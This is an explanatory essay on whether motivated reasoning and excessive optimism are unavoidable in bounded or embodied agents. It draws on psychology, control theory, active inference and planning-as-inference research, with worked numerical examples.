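# Whether motivated reasoning and excessive optimism are inevitable in embodied or bounded agents

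## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish for a particular conclusion, usually without the reasoner noticing. Excessive optimism is a related habit of expecting better outcomes than those that occur. Psychologists have studied both in people for decades, mostly taking the human mind as given. The wider question is whether these habits would appear in any agent, animal or machine, that must act in the world with limited knowledge and computing power, or whether they are peculiar to the way human brains evolved. People disagree about this partly because they use the same words for different things.

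### Four habits that are easy to confuse

*Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an everyday example. Someone has spent the evening playing Civilization, a turn-based strategy game. At ten o'clock the player knows it is time for bed, but then thinks that the middle of a turn is a bad place to stop and that going to bed a little late won't do much harm, and keeps playing.

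In motivated reasoning, a desire biases the search for arguments. The player looks only for reasons to go on, and stops looking once one seems good enough. Wishful thinking is giving an outcome a higher probability because one wants it, which can happen without any argument. The player puts the chance of feeling fine tomorrow at 80%, but would say 50% if a friend were the one staying up.

Excessive optimism means expecting better outcomes, on average, than those that occur, so identifying it requires a record of many evenings. Suppose the player expects to stop at 10:30 each night but stops, on average, at 11:40. Those expectations are too optimistic whatever their cause, and a player who merely misjudges how long a turn takes would have the same record. Confabulation means sincerely giving a false or unfounded explanation. Asked the next morning about the late night, the player confabulates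 by sincerely answering that there was a war to finish, although the game went on just as long on other nights without a war.

Motivated reasoning and excessive optimism can each occur without the other, so an argument that some kind of agent must be too optimistic does not show that it must also reason toward the conclusions it wants.

Two commenters on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* disagree about where ignorance ends and motivated reasoning begins. One holds that a player who never knew that people need sleep is merely ignorant, because motivated reasoning requires setting aside knowledge one would normally use. The other replies that people also avoid learning what they would rather not know, and that this is more typical. The definition used here covers both setting aside knowledge and avoiding it, since in both cases a wish changes what the reasoner considers.

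### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the subject its modern form in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which defines motivation as any wish about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular one. People with accuracy goals tend to use the methods of reasoning they think most appropriate, while those with directional goals tend to use the methods most likely to give the answer they want. Today, "motivated reasoning" nearly always means the directional kind. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in their review *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, add that the two goals are separate and that one person can hold both strongly at once. For example, a coffee drinker who reads that coffee is unhealthy may badly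 want to know whether it is true and also badly want it to be false.

Accuracy goals can reduce errors in judgment. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions, but only if they learned they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. The goal therefore seems to affect how people take in evidence more than the judgments they report. But people who want to be right still make mistakes when they don't know a better method.

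In Kunda's account, directional goals have limits too, because people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search memory for supporting facts and combine them into new theories, without noticing that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. When the case against the conclusion is strong enough, they give it up. Motivated reasoning is therefore much narrower than believing whatever one likes, and any theory that predicts unlimited self-deception is too strong.

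All this evidence is hard to interpret because people very often already believe what they want to be true, and a person who doubts a report that clashes with everything else they know may be doing nothing wrong. In the 1970s, critics used this point to reinterpret the whole experimental literature without reference to wishes. Hutmacher and colleagues consider the problem still open in their review, though they describe a partial way around it. In a 2024 experiment, Celniker and Ditto asked participants separately whether a policy works and whether they support it, then had them judge the quality of a fictitious study of that policy. Both answers predicted the judgments, but beliefs and wishes influence each other, so measuring them separately does not fully separate their effects. This problem matters for the general question because an agent with no wishes could show some of the same stubbornness.

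### Bounded and embodied agents

A bounded agent has limited information, memory, time and computation. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed replacing the all-knowing chooser of economic theory with one whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that organisms have. In 1957 he called this bounded rationality. Simon's example is someone selling a house as offers come in one at a time. The seller can decide on a price that is good enough, say $15,000, and take the first offer above it, without knowing the best price obtainable. Simon also pointed out that some of the constraints on an organism's choices are internal, such as how fast it can run and how much it can compute.

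The phrase has since spread to cover many theories of how limited agents do or should decide, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes. A sharper notion comes from computer science. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), begin with the perfectly rational agent, which at every instant takes the action with the highest expected value given what it has observed. No real chess computer can do that, because working out the best move takes far longer than the clock allows. They therefore ask for the best program instead of the best move. Fix a machine M and a set of environments E, and let V(l, M, E) be the average score that program l earns when M runs it in E. The bounded-optimal program is

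l* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all the programs that M can run.

A chess-playing agent on a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory is bounded-optimal if it runs the program with the best expected results under tournament rules. Of the vast number of programs that fit in that memory, one must be the best, even if nobody knows which.

The definition scores only behaviour, not belief. If the best program for some small machine contains overly optimistic estimates, those estimates are part of the optimal design. Whether this ever happens is a substantial question that the word "optimal" does not settle.

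An embodied agent senses and acts through a body or other physical system and must keep that system within working limits. A mouse has to keep its temperature and blood sugar in range, and a warehouse robot has to reach its charger before the battery dies. Every embodied agent is bounded, since no body holds unlimited memory, but some bounded agents have no body to maintain, such as a program that only forecasts election results. An argument that starts from hunger or body temperature therefore applies to fewer agents than one that starts from having too little data.

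### Four strengths of "inevitable"

The post about the late-night player and the comments beneath it contain four claims about how deep the habit goes, each of which needs different evidence.

1. It is true of anything that acts. A commenter who designs control systems for a living argues that motivated reasoning belongs to "any mind that tries to do anything to the outside world". A claim this strong covers thermostats, and one device that acts well without expecting what it aims at would refute it.
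2. It is true of any bounded learner. Simple devices that never learn are then beside the point. The counterexample would have to be an agent that learns from limited data with limited computation and still shows no lean toward what it wants.
3. It is a default that an agent can correct at a cost. On this view the habit appears unless something works against it, and what needs measuring is the price of the correction in time, memory, effort or lost performance.
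4. It is an accident of human ancestry. Agents with a different history would lack it. Finding it in distantly related animals would count against this, as would finding it in machines that learned nothing from people. Language models are weaker evidence, because they learn from human writing and could have picked the habit up there.

*Why Motivated Reasoning?* defends the view that motivated reasoning is an accident. It suggests that long-range planning is a recent addition to the human brain and that an older, short-sighted planning system has by chance found ways to mislead it. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replies in the comments that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation. Byrnes thinks that human and other mammalian brains plan by searching for thoughts that seem good, and that such a search will naturally discover that it can avoid an unpleasant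 possibility by not thinking about it. Byrnes limits this claim to one kind of algorithm, rather than extending it to all bounded learners, and leaves open whether a different kind could do the same job. Byrnes also lists partial remedies, including the way anxiety forces attention onto a problem and the practice in some companies of appointing people to attack a plan. Because these remedies have side effects and do not fully work, this position is close to the view that motivated reasoning is a default that can be corrected, but with serious drawbacks.

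The answer can also depend on the mechanism. Optimism that comes from noisy estimates may be inevitable for nearly every learner, while a preference for flattering stories about oneself may be inevitable only for social apes.

### How to recognise a biased belief

Calling a belief biased requires some standard, and probability theory supplies one that works even before the truth comes out. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Take a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up. The laws of probability require that

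P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E).

The left side is the current belief, and the right side is the average of the two beliefs one might hold after looking, each weighted by how likely it is. The two sides must be equal, so a reasoner who updates correctly cannot expect its belief to rise or fall on average.

Suppose a job applicant puts the chance of an offer at 50% and is waiting to hear how the interview went. Good and bad news are equally likely. Good news should raise the estimate to 80% and bad news should lower it to 20%, so the average stays at 50%. A second applicant also starts at 50% and rises to 80% on good news, but falls only to 40% on bad news, for an average of 60%. Before hearing anything, this applicant could predict becoming ten percentage points more hopeful on average, even though no evidence justifies the increase.

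However, uneven reactions alone don't prove a violation. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a theory and has a 90% chance of seeing mild confirmation that would raise their confidence to 95%. If the confirmation fails to appear, their confidence must fall to 45%, because each change has to be weighted by its probability. The extreme violation is a belief that every possible observation strengthens. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described witch trials in which a wicked life was taken as proof of guilt, and so was a virtuous one, since witches were said to pretend to be good.

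Calibration is a second standard and, unlike the first, it requires data on outcomes. A reasoner is calibrated if the events it gives 70% happen 70% of the time. Over a thousand such interviews, the second applicant's 80% forecasts would come true 80% of the time. All of the excess optimism would be in the response to bad news, where the 40% forecasts would come true only 20% of the time.

The first standard is harder to apply from outside. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) shows that a reasoner's average belief must stay the same only if the reasoner is right about how often each kind of news arrives. Someone who starts at 50% can coherently move to 80% after good news and 40% after bad news if they expect good news a quarter of the time, because a quarter of 80 plus three quarters of 40 is 50. If good news then comes half the time, their beliefs will rise on average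 because they were too pessimistic about the news.

Distrust can have a similar effect. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) describe a student whose advisor is generous with praise whatever the quality of the work. The student does not fully trust this description of the advisor and allows for the possibility that criticism is common. Criticism therefore surprises the student less than it should and lowers the student's opinion of the work too little, so on average that opinion rises without any wishful thinking. The paper also separates two patterns that look alike in a single case. Hope should push beliefs toward one particular outcome regardless of what one believed before, while stubbornness pushes them toward whatever one already believed.

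Some published tests of belief updating do not detect excessive hope. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured the beliefs that language models expressed at the start and end of their reasoning on many questions, and fitted a line that predicts the change from the starting belief. Correct updating gives a slope of zero. Positive slopes were widespread, so the models tended to move further toward the side they already favoured. But an agent that added a flat ten points to its belief in everything it hoped for would also get a slope of zero. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls, two quantities that are equal on average for a correct reasoner. With squared changes as the measure of movement and p(1 − p) as the measure of uncertainty, the over-hopeful applicant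 also passes this test, because both quantities come to 0.05. Both tests are good at finding beliefs that move too little or too much. To find motivated reasoning, a test must also vary what the agent wants while holding the evidence fixed.

Some philosophers, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, argue that full consistency is the wrong standard for people because nobody can check all their beliefs for it. Avoiding motivated reasoning and excessive optimism doesn't require full consistency with the laws of probability, only that an agent's errors not lean toward what it wants. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a bet on a remote digit of pi, where computing the digit may take more effort than the prize is worth. Someone who skips the computation doesn't know the digit, but can give each of the ten possibilities a probability of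 10% and so favor none of them. Limits on computation guarantee errors, but it takes a further argument to show that those errors must favor what the agent wants.

### Optimistic beliefs and optimistic actions

Bold behaviour is poor evidence of an optimistic belief. Suppose entering a competition costs $50 in time and the prize is $1,000. An entrant who accurately puts the chance of winning at 10% should enter, because the average winnings are $100, even though they think they will probably lose. An entrant who wrongly puts the chance at 30% will enter too. To tell them apart, an observer would have to ask for their odds or raise the entry cost to $200, at which point only the second should still enter.

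An agent can be optimistic in its predictions or in the policy it uses to turn predictions into actions. An agent with accurate beliefs can sensibly try options that will probably fail, if the rare success is valuable or informative enough.

A control engineer commenting on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* maintains that nobody can try to win without expecting to win, and that this is why coaches tell players to believe. But the engineer also describes a competitor who concludes "I'm going to lose" and still gives full effort, having replaced the aim of winning with the aim of never losing unnecessarily. If an agent can always restate its aim like that, it can keep its forecast honest without reducing its effort. A small machine may not have the capacity to do this. If it has to use one stored number as both its forecast and its motivation to act, the program that scores best on that machine could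 be one that gets the forecast wrong.

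## Whether acting requires expecting to succeed

The boldest of the four claims about how deep motivated reasoning goes is that it occurs in everything that acts. A control engineer defends this claim in the comments on *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, arguing that a device that controls its surroundings has to expect the outcome it is set to produce, because that is how control works. The engineer's example is a temperature controller, which is simple enough to check with arithmetic.

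### The temperature controller

The controller reads a thermometer and runs a Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates the room's true temperature by combining noisy readings with a model of how the temperature changes. Suppose the estimate is 68°F, the set point (the temperature the owner has chosen) is 70°F, and each unit of heat warms the room by one degree. The controller puts out two units, and its model predicts that the next temperature will be 70°F. If the prediction were 69.9°F, a little more heat would bring it closer to the set point, so the controller's output would not be optimal. The engineer concludes that an optimal controller's predicted temperature always equals the set point, as long as the heater has power to spare.

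When the heater is weaker than the controller's model assumes, the controller keeps predicting 70°F while the room stays colder. A controller with integral action keeps raising its output for as long as the error lasts, which may burn out the heating element. The engineer compares this to someone beating their head against a wall because they are sure they will get through. In both cases, the remedy is a more accurate model of the agent's limits.

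Another commenter objects that a controller which relies on predictions must choose its output before it can measure the result. It therefore needs a conditional prediction for each possible output, such as 69°F for one unit of heat, 70°F for two and 71°F for three. If it predicted 70°F for every output, the predictions would give it no basis for choosing. The commenter adds that some controllers, such as a thermostat that turns the heater on below one temperature and off above another, make no predictions.

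The engineer answers that most controllers never draw up such a list. The designer did the comparing when creating the formula that turns the current estimate into an output, and the filter forecasts only the result of the output actually sent. The engineer also thinks one can describe a simple thermostat as predicting, since its metal strip closes the circuit just when more heat would help.

The engineer is right that a controller can do without the list. But a prediction that matches the goal is not a sign of bias if the controller chose its output to produce the match. When the set point is raised to 72°F, the prediction rises to 72°F too because the controller has increased its output from two units to four. If the output stays at two units, the model predicts 70°F regardless of the set point. Wishful thinking would mean that the forecast for a fixed output changed with the set point.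 That doesn't happen even in the controller with the weak heater, which has a wrong figure for the heater's strength. If the heater were stronger than the model assumes, the same program would underestimate the effect of its output.

Many optimal controllers don't even predict that they will hit the set point at the next step, because effort has a price. Let x be the gap between the room's temperature and the set point, let u be the heat added, and suppose each step turns the gap into x + u. A common way to score a controller is to add up x² + r·u² over all the steps, where r is the price of effort, and the controller with the lowest total is the best. Over a long run the best rule has the form

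u = −K·x.

If effort carries no penalty (r = 0), K is 1 and the controller closes the whole gap at once, as in the engineer's case. If r = 2, K is one half. When the room is four degrees too cold, the controller forecasts that it will be two degrees too cold after the next step and one degree too cold after that. No other rule scores better, even though the controller has power to spare and forecasts that the room will miss the set point.

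The engineer can reply that in cases like this the device is really aiming at the path it predicts, but if a controller's aim is by definition whatever it predicts, the claim that controllers expect to reach their aims can't be false. The original set point also explains behavior that the predicted path does not. Suppose the set point is 70°F, but on a freezing night the heater can bring the room to only 66°F, and the controller's model includes this limit. The controller runs the heater at full power and predicts 66°F. If someone then installs a stronger heater and updates the model, the room goes to 70°F, which the set point explains and the earlier prediction does not.

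The engineer's claim that nobody can try to win without expecting to win is also wrong. The entrant who pays $50 for a 10% chance at $1,000 acts sensibly while expecting to lose, and a runner can give full effort while expecting throughout the race to lose.

A critic in the same thread doubts that the weak heater illustrates motivated reasoning. Suppose the room needs 100 joules and the heater can safely deliver 50. Motivated reasoning would be to put out 50 joules and predict that this will be enough. The engineer's controller instead commands 100, which would heat the room but risk damage, and the critic calls that tunnel vision. The critic also points out that someone who infers a controller's expectations from its actions can't tell whether it lacks information about its heater or has it and doesn't use it.

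An engineer can best tell whether a thermostat is ignoring its heater's limit by inspecting how it works. A metal-strip thermostat can't be ignoring the limit because it has nowhere to store it. A digital controller might contain code that keeps altering the temperature estimate until the required output falls within the heater's range. That would be motivated reasoning, but controlling temperature doesn't require such code.

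### Beliefs that an observer supplies

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives the engineer's claim some support. It considers an agent with internal states x in an environment with states y. An observer picks out a "good set" G of combined states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. These beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and senses. Because R lies inside G, they also always imply that the goal is met and will stay met, so in this sense every good regulator expects to succeed.

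However, these beliefs needn't be too optimistic. If the system starts inside R, the regulator will succeed, so the belief is true. The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and which an observer can credit with the permanent belief that the door will stay open. Virgo and colleagues doubt that anyone should take that interpretation seriously, though they would take a similar one seriously for a detective, whose internal state changes with each clue.

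*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between being a model and having one. A Watt governor, the spinning weights that regulate the speed of a steam engine, is a model of its surroundings only from an outside observer's point of view, whereas a brain has a model if it runs a predictive one to interpret its senses. Only an agent that has a model can hold a biased belief in the usual sense, because its estimates can be wrong regardless of how an observer describes the agent. The engineer's claim therefore holds for everything that acts successfully only if "expecting" is defined broadly enough to include what a doorstop does.

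### How active inference produces movement

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, makes a similar claim about brains, which do have models. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to minimize the mismatch, called prediction error. It can do this by changing the prediction, which is perception, or by changing the input, which is action.

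When someone starts to reach for a cup, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm moving toward it, while signals from the muscles and joints indicate that the arm is still at rest. *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* (2016) describes how the predictions travel down to the brainstem and spinal cord, where ordinary reflexes cancel the error by producing the predicted movement, so the brain never issues a separate command to move.

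Hunger works the same way on this account. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark suggest that the body may keep expecting adequate blood glucose throughout a famine. The shortfall registers as an error, which the animal removes by looking for food.

Whether the prediction or the world gives way depends on precision, which is the confidence the brain assigns to a signal and is the inverse of its variance. The robotics paper *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2022) contains a simple version of the mathematics. Let y be the sensor reading, g the goal, v the variance assigned to the sensor and w the variance assigned to the goal. When the belief m has settled,

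m = (w·y + v·g) / (v + w).

The belief is a weighted average of the sensor reading and the agent's goal. Suppose a robot's joint is at 20 degrees, its goal is 60 degrees, and the sensor and goal have equal variances. The controller's belief is then 40 degrees. The gap between the belief and the reading drives the motor, so the joint turns until the reading, belief and goal are all 60 degrees. If the goal had very low precision (a very large w), the belief would stay close to 20 degrees and the motor would exert little force.

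According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, some of people's predictions about the body are precise from birth, while other predictions gain precision through habit or from parents and peers. A hunger striker temporarily gives an ideological expectation more precision than the expectation of being fed. A child who sees herself as a math whiz and finds out that she isn't may revise that view, which then functions as an ordinary belief instead of a goal.

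### The dark room debate

If the brain's only aim is to keep prediction error low, it could find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing would surprise it. The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived this old puzzle in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2020. A common reply is that living things leave because they don't predict staying in dark rooms without food. Sun and Firestone worried that this reply is trivial.

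Van de Cruys and colleagues responded that predictive models "can (must) be optimistically biased". An animal that expects a full stomach accumulates prediction error as it gets hungrier, until it has to leave. They extend the point beyond bodily needs, arguing that agents start with more confidence in good outcomes than the evidence warrants, because often the only way to find out whether an outcome is attainable is to act as if it were. This optimism is limited, they add, because an agent that expects too much is soon disappointed and loses confidence. They also see no essential difference between goals and predictions.

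Seth, Millidge and colleagues gave a second reply in *Curious Inferences*. An agent that wants to keep its errors low over the long run has to learn how the world works, so it will leave the room to explore even if this brings more surprises at first. They welcome the appeal to optimism, but this kind of exploration doesn't depend on it. An agent can open a door to find out what is behind it without overestimating the chance of finding something good.

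Sun and Firestone answer both replies in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020). They first imagine a "Homeostatic Room" where an intravenous drip and a thermostat keep every bodily function in range. Most people would still want to leave. Defenders of the theory could say that people also predict friends and hikes, but Sun and Firestone think this brings desires back in, because calling a prediction optimistic means that it matches what someone wants. A feast with friends is an optimistic prediction for one person but not for an ascetic who wants a day of solitary meditation. A theory meant to replace desires with predictions would then need desires to determine which predictions are optimistic.

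Their other objection concerns predictions that people hope will turn out false. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If people acted to make their predictions come true, this person should drink more, and the friends, having heard the prediction, should encourage it. Expecting a stock-market crash also doesn't make people want to cause one. Sun and Firestone consider the reply that people don't know their real predictions, but this would require an implausible degree of self-ignorance.

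Active inference has a better answer. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that precise predictions about the body's own position trigger movement, and that the brain also learns when to act on an error and when to revise a belief. The drinker could therefore hold a forecast of getting drunk that triggers no movement, along with predictions of the movements involved in leaving the cash at home. This explains how someone can forecast the evening accurately and still try to change it, but the theory now has one kind of prediction that a person would bet on and another that starts movements, and these do much the same jobs as beliefs and desires.

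The philosopher Colin Klein doubts that correcting errors is a good general method of control. In an unpublished letter about the debate, *Predictive Processing* (Klein, 2020), he notes that testing and revising guesses takes time, which is a serious drawback when a lion is approaching. He quotes Conant and Ashby, early theorists of control, who called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and suggested that its limits led to the evolution of control that acts before an error arises. If they were right, many successful agents have good reason not to rely on error correction.

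### Whether all thinking is wishful

Friston took the argument further that year with the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Katarzyna Jaśko. *All Thinking is 'Wishful' Thinking* (Kruglanski, Jaśko and Friston, 2020) combines active inference with a theory of why people want or avoid knowledge. It concludes that nobody could form knowledge without motivation, and rejects the usual view that motivation competes with cognition. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* illustrates the idea with exam grades. A student who thinks the exam went well goes to look at the posted results, while one who expects a failing grade goes to get something to eat.

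Any agent that can't examine everything has to choose what to examine, and what it cares about will influence the choice. In that sense the title is probably right about all bounded agents, but it uses "wishful" more broadly than the definition used here, which requires a raised probability. A student who puts the chance of failure at 70% and goes to lunch to avoid the evidence can still put it at 70% afterward. The student's wish led to the avoidance, which is one ingredient of motivated reasoning, but did not make the student more hopeful. Avoidance leads to excessive optimism only if something else goes wrong, such as the student later treating the lack of bad news as good news.

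Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, accept that all thinking is wishful in this neutral sense, but they point out that one can also "wish" for doom and look for signs of it. They therefore object to how the dark room debate used the word "optimism". An agent that seeks out a dark room also expects to reach it, and nobody would call that optimistic.

Fisher and Hohwy propose a different "universal optimism bias". They argue that every living thing constantly resists disorder and eventually fails. To go on existing, it must act as if the world offers opportunities to survive. They therefore predict that all active systems, perhaps including machine-learning agents, will update more on gains than on losses, and they present this as a hypothesis that observation could overturn. Their argument doesn't establish that the bias is necessary, because they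 define optimism bias as overestimating the chance of good outcomes, and survival doesn't require an overestimate. An animal that correctly estimates its chance of surviving the winter at 60% still has good reason to look for food.

The dispute over desires continues. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that active inference does not need to separate beliefs from desires. On this account, a desire is itself a layered inference that starts from how the agent's feelings are changing and ends with how much confidence to place in each course of action. Even if this is correct, it leaves open whether an agent's estimate of a fact, such as the position of its arm, changes when its desires do.

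### Whether the agent would bet on it

A simple test of whether a prediction is a belief is whether the agent relies on it for anything besides pursuing the goal, such as placing a bet. By this test, the body's prediction of adequate glucose during a famine looks like a goal. A starving body burns its fat reserves and slows its metabolism, which would make no sense if it relied on having enough glucose. The body must also have an accurate signal of the shortage, or it would have no error to act on.

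The standard active inference controller for robots gives a different result. In the example above, it estimated that a joint at 20 degrees was at 40. Baioumy and colleagues show that if the controller also estimates its sensor's noise by comparing readings with these estimates, it counts the 20-degree gap as noise, even if the sensor is perfect. They also show that using the gap to check for broken sensors raises false alarms, and that if an obstacle blocks the arm, the gap never closes, so the motor command grows until it reaches its maximum. This is wishful thinking in a literal sense, since the estimate leans toward the goal and the rest of the machine relies on it.

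But the bias comes from a design choice. Baioumy and colleagues built a second controller in which the goal appears only in the rule for choosing actions, so that it no longer pulls on the estimate of where the arm is. The unbiased version performed better, both on a simulated arm with two joints and on a real one with seven. Both versions use active inference. An algebraic result in *Application of the Free Energy Principle to Estimation and Control* (2019) points the same way. Even when the goals take the form of probability distributions, as active inference prefers, the controller can reduce to the classical optimal one, which estimates the present state with an ordinary Kalman filter. The goal is then written in the notation of a belief without distorting the belief about the present. (Planning methods that assume the goal has been reached and work backward to the actions carry a separate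 risk of bias.)

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) sets out the separation principle, a theorem from classical control theory. An engineer can design the estimator from the properties of the sensors and the noise, design the control rule as if the state were known exactly, and then connect the two. No other controller limited to the same measurements does better on average. This works because the estimator receives each control action and can account for its effect, so the uncertainty of the estimate doesn't depend on the actions chosen. For the problems the theorem covers, an agent whose estimates ignore its goals can therefore perform as well as any agent with the same measurements. This refutes the claim that anything that acts must be biased toward expecting what it wants.

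However, the theorem has demanding conditions, which Baltieri and Buckley (2019) list in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*: the world must be linear, the noise must be of a simple kind with known properties, the cost function must be quadratic, and the agent must know every force acting on it. They tested what happens when the last condition fails. Their simulated agent was a block on a frictionless surface that had to bring itself to rest at a target point. With the classical controller, the agent did this well until it was subjected to an outside force missing from its model. The agent then drifted away from the target and misjudged its own position and speed.

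Baltieri and Buckley gave a second block an active inference controller with a false belief that a spring was pulling the block toward the target and a damper was slowing it down. This controller coped with the unknown force, but its success doesn't show that false beliefs are necessary. Baltieri and Buckley prove that in linear models the mechanism is equivalent to integral action, the same steady increase in effort that can burn out a weak heater. Engineers routinely add integral action to classical controllers while leaving the state estimate unbiased. However, an agent that uses the imaginary spring needs neither a record of its own motor commands nor a model of the disturbance, which could matter to an animal or a machine with very little memory.

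## Planning by assuming the goal has been reached

A planner can estimate the present accurately and still be wrong about the future because of how it uses its goal. Planning as inference means choosing actions by assuming the goal has been reached and inferring which actions would have led to it, much as a doctor infers the likely cause of a rash. Researchers like the approach because they can plan with general-purpose tools for probabilistic reasoning. Active inference belongs to the same family of methods.

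### From rewards to probabilities

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the standard version. The planner has a model of how likely each event is after each action, and a reward r for each step. For every step, Levine adds an imaginary variable that is true if the step went optimally, and sets the probability of this at exp(r). Each extra point of reward therefore makes "optimal" about 2.7 times as likely. (The rewards must not be positive if exp(r) is to be a probability, but subtracting the same amount from all of them doesn't affect the plan.)

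The planner then supposes that every step was optimal and uses Bayes' rule to infer what probably happened. If all actions were equally likely beforehand, each possible course of events gets

weight = probability of its chance events × exp(total reward).

For each possible action, the planner adds up the weights of all the courses of events that begin with it. The planner then picks an action with probability proportional to that action's sum.

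This works well if each action has only one possible result. An action that always gives a reward of 2 gets a weight of e² = 7.4, and one that always gives a reward of 1 gets e¹ = 2.7, so the planner picks the better action 73% of the time.

### How assuming success changes the odds

Suppose instead that the planner can take a safe option that pays 2 or a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.25 and nothing otherwise. The gamble is the worse choice because it pays only 1 on average. The safe option again has a weight of 7.4. Winning the gamble has a weight of 0.25 × e⁴ = 13.65, and losing it has a weight of 0.75 × e⁰ = 0.75, for a total of 14.4. The planner therefore gambles 66% of the time. Because winning accounts for 13.65 of the gamble's total weight of 14.4, the planner also treats its chance of winning as 95%. It expects to earn 3.2 on average but earns only 1.3, which is less than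 it would get by flipping a coin to choose between the two options.

A good result can come from a good choice or from good luck, and both become more probable once we assume the result. The 95% is correct given that the result was good, but a decision has to be based on the odds before the result is known. For example, nearly everyone who got rich from the lottery held a winning ticket, but someone deciding whether to buy a ticket needs the odds for all players.

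Levine describes the faulty planner as one that assumes it can influence chance events as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true odds. In the example, raising the chance of winning to 95% raises the gamble's average payoff to 3.8. Subtracting the penalty of 1.1 leaves 2.7, which is more than the safe option's 2. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same bias in planners that condition on reaching a goal, which favor courses of events in which they reach it by luck, even when such luck is unlikely.

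Levine corrects this by holding the odds fixed and letting only the probabilities of the actions change. In a one-step choice like this, each action's weight then depends on its average reward. The gamble gets a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.7 and the safe option gets e² ≈ 7.4, so the planner gambles 27% of the time and still puts the gamble's chance of winning at 25%. It still gambles sometimes because these methods are designed to keep choices varied, but it gambles less often as the stakes rise. If all the payoffs triple, the corrected planner gambles 5% of the time and the uncorrected one 99%.

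*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the problem in another way. Its method infers a policy, or a rule for what to do in each situation, without assuming that success has already been observed.

Choosing the gamble doesn't prove that a planner has a false belief. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, use a formula with an adjustable appetite for risk, λ. It rates an action at

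(1/λ) · log(average of exp(λ · reward)).

With λ = 1, the gamble scores 2.7 and beats the safe option, even though the average uses the true odds. With λ = 0.1 it scores 1.2, and as λ approaches zero the score approaches the true average of 1. A planner with a high λ may simply like risk, unless it would also place side bets based on the 95% figure. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also show that the kinds of inference earlier researchers used for planning are adequate only where there is little randomness.

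### Treating one's own choice as evidence

A model that learns by watching others can make a similar mistake about facts that are already settled. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model that learns from records of the expert, without being told where the prize was, correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize.

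If the model now has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because in its experience the box someone opened always did. The true chance is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

A longer example uses five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. When the model imitates the expert, playing machine 3 multiplies by six the model's odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best. A loss should cut those odds to a third, so playing and losing doubles them. The model therefore becomes more confident in a machine each time it plays it and loses. In two of three twenty-round runs, the model settled on a wrong machine.

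The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which means the model learns from what follows an action but not from the fact that it took the action. A loss then correctly cuts the odds to a third. With this change, the model found the best machine in all three runs.

This error doesn't always favor the agent's goal. The model predicts a prize because the expert was good at finding prizes. If it had learned from someone who always opened the wrong box, it would predict a frog with certainty. But Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is also an action. A planner that assumes it has reached its goal can therefore draw false conclusions about hidden facts, and these conclusions favor the goal.

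They extend the point to language models, which generate text and then read it back as part of the conversation. In an imagined exchange, a fast-food assistant keeps announcing cheeseburgers even though the customer has said twice that the menu has tacos. The problem is small when the conversation contains enough information to settle the question.

### Asking for a high score

The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns from recorded attempts at a task to predict each action from the situation and the total reward that followed, called the return. To use it, someone specifies a high return, and the model outputs the action that usually preceded a return that high.

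If the records contain equal numbers of safe choices and gambles from the earlier example, every attempt that returned 4 was a gamble. A model given a target return of 4 will therefore always gamble and earn 1 on average. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the Decision Transformer's optimism to setting the target at the highest return in the data.

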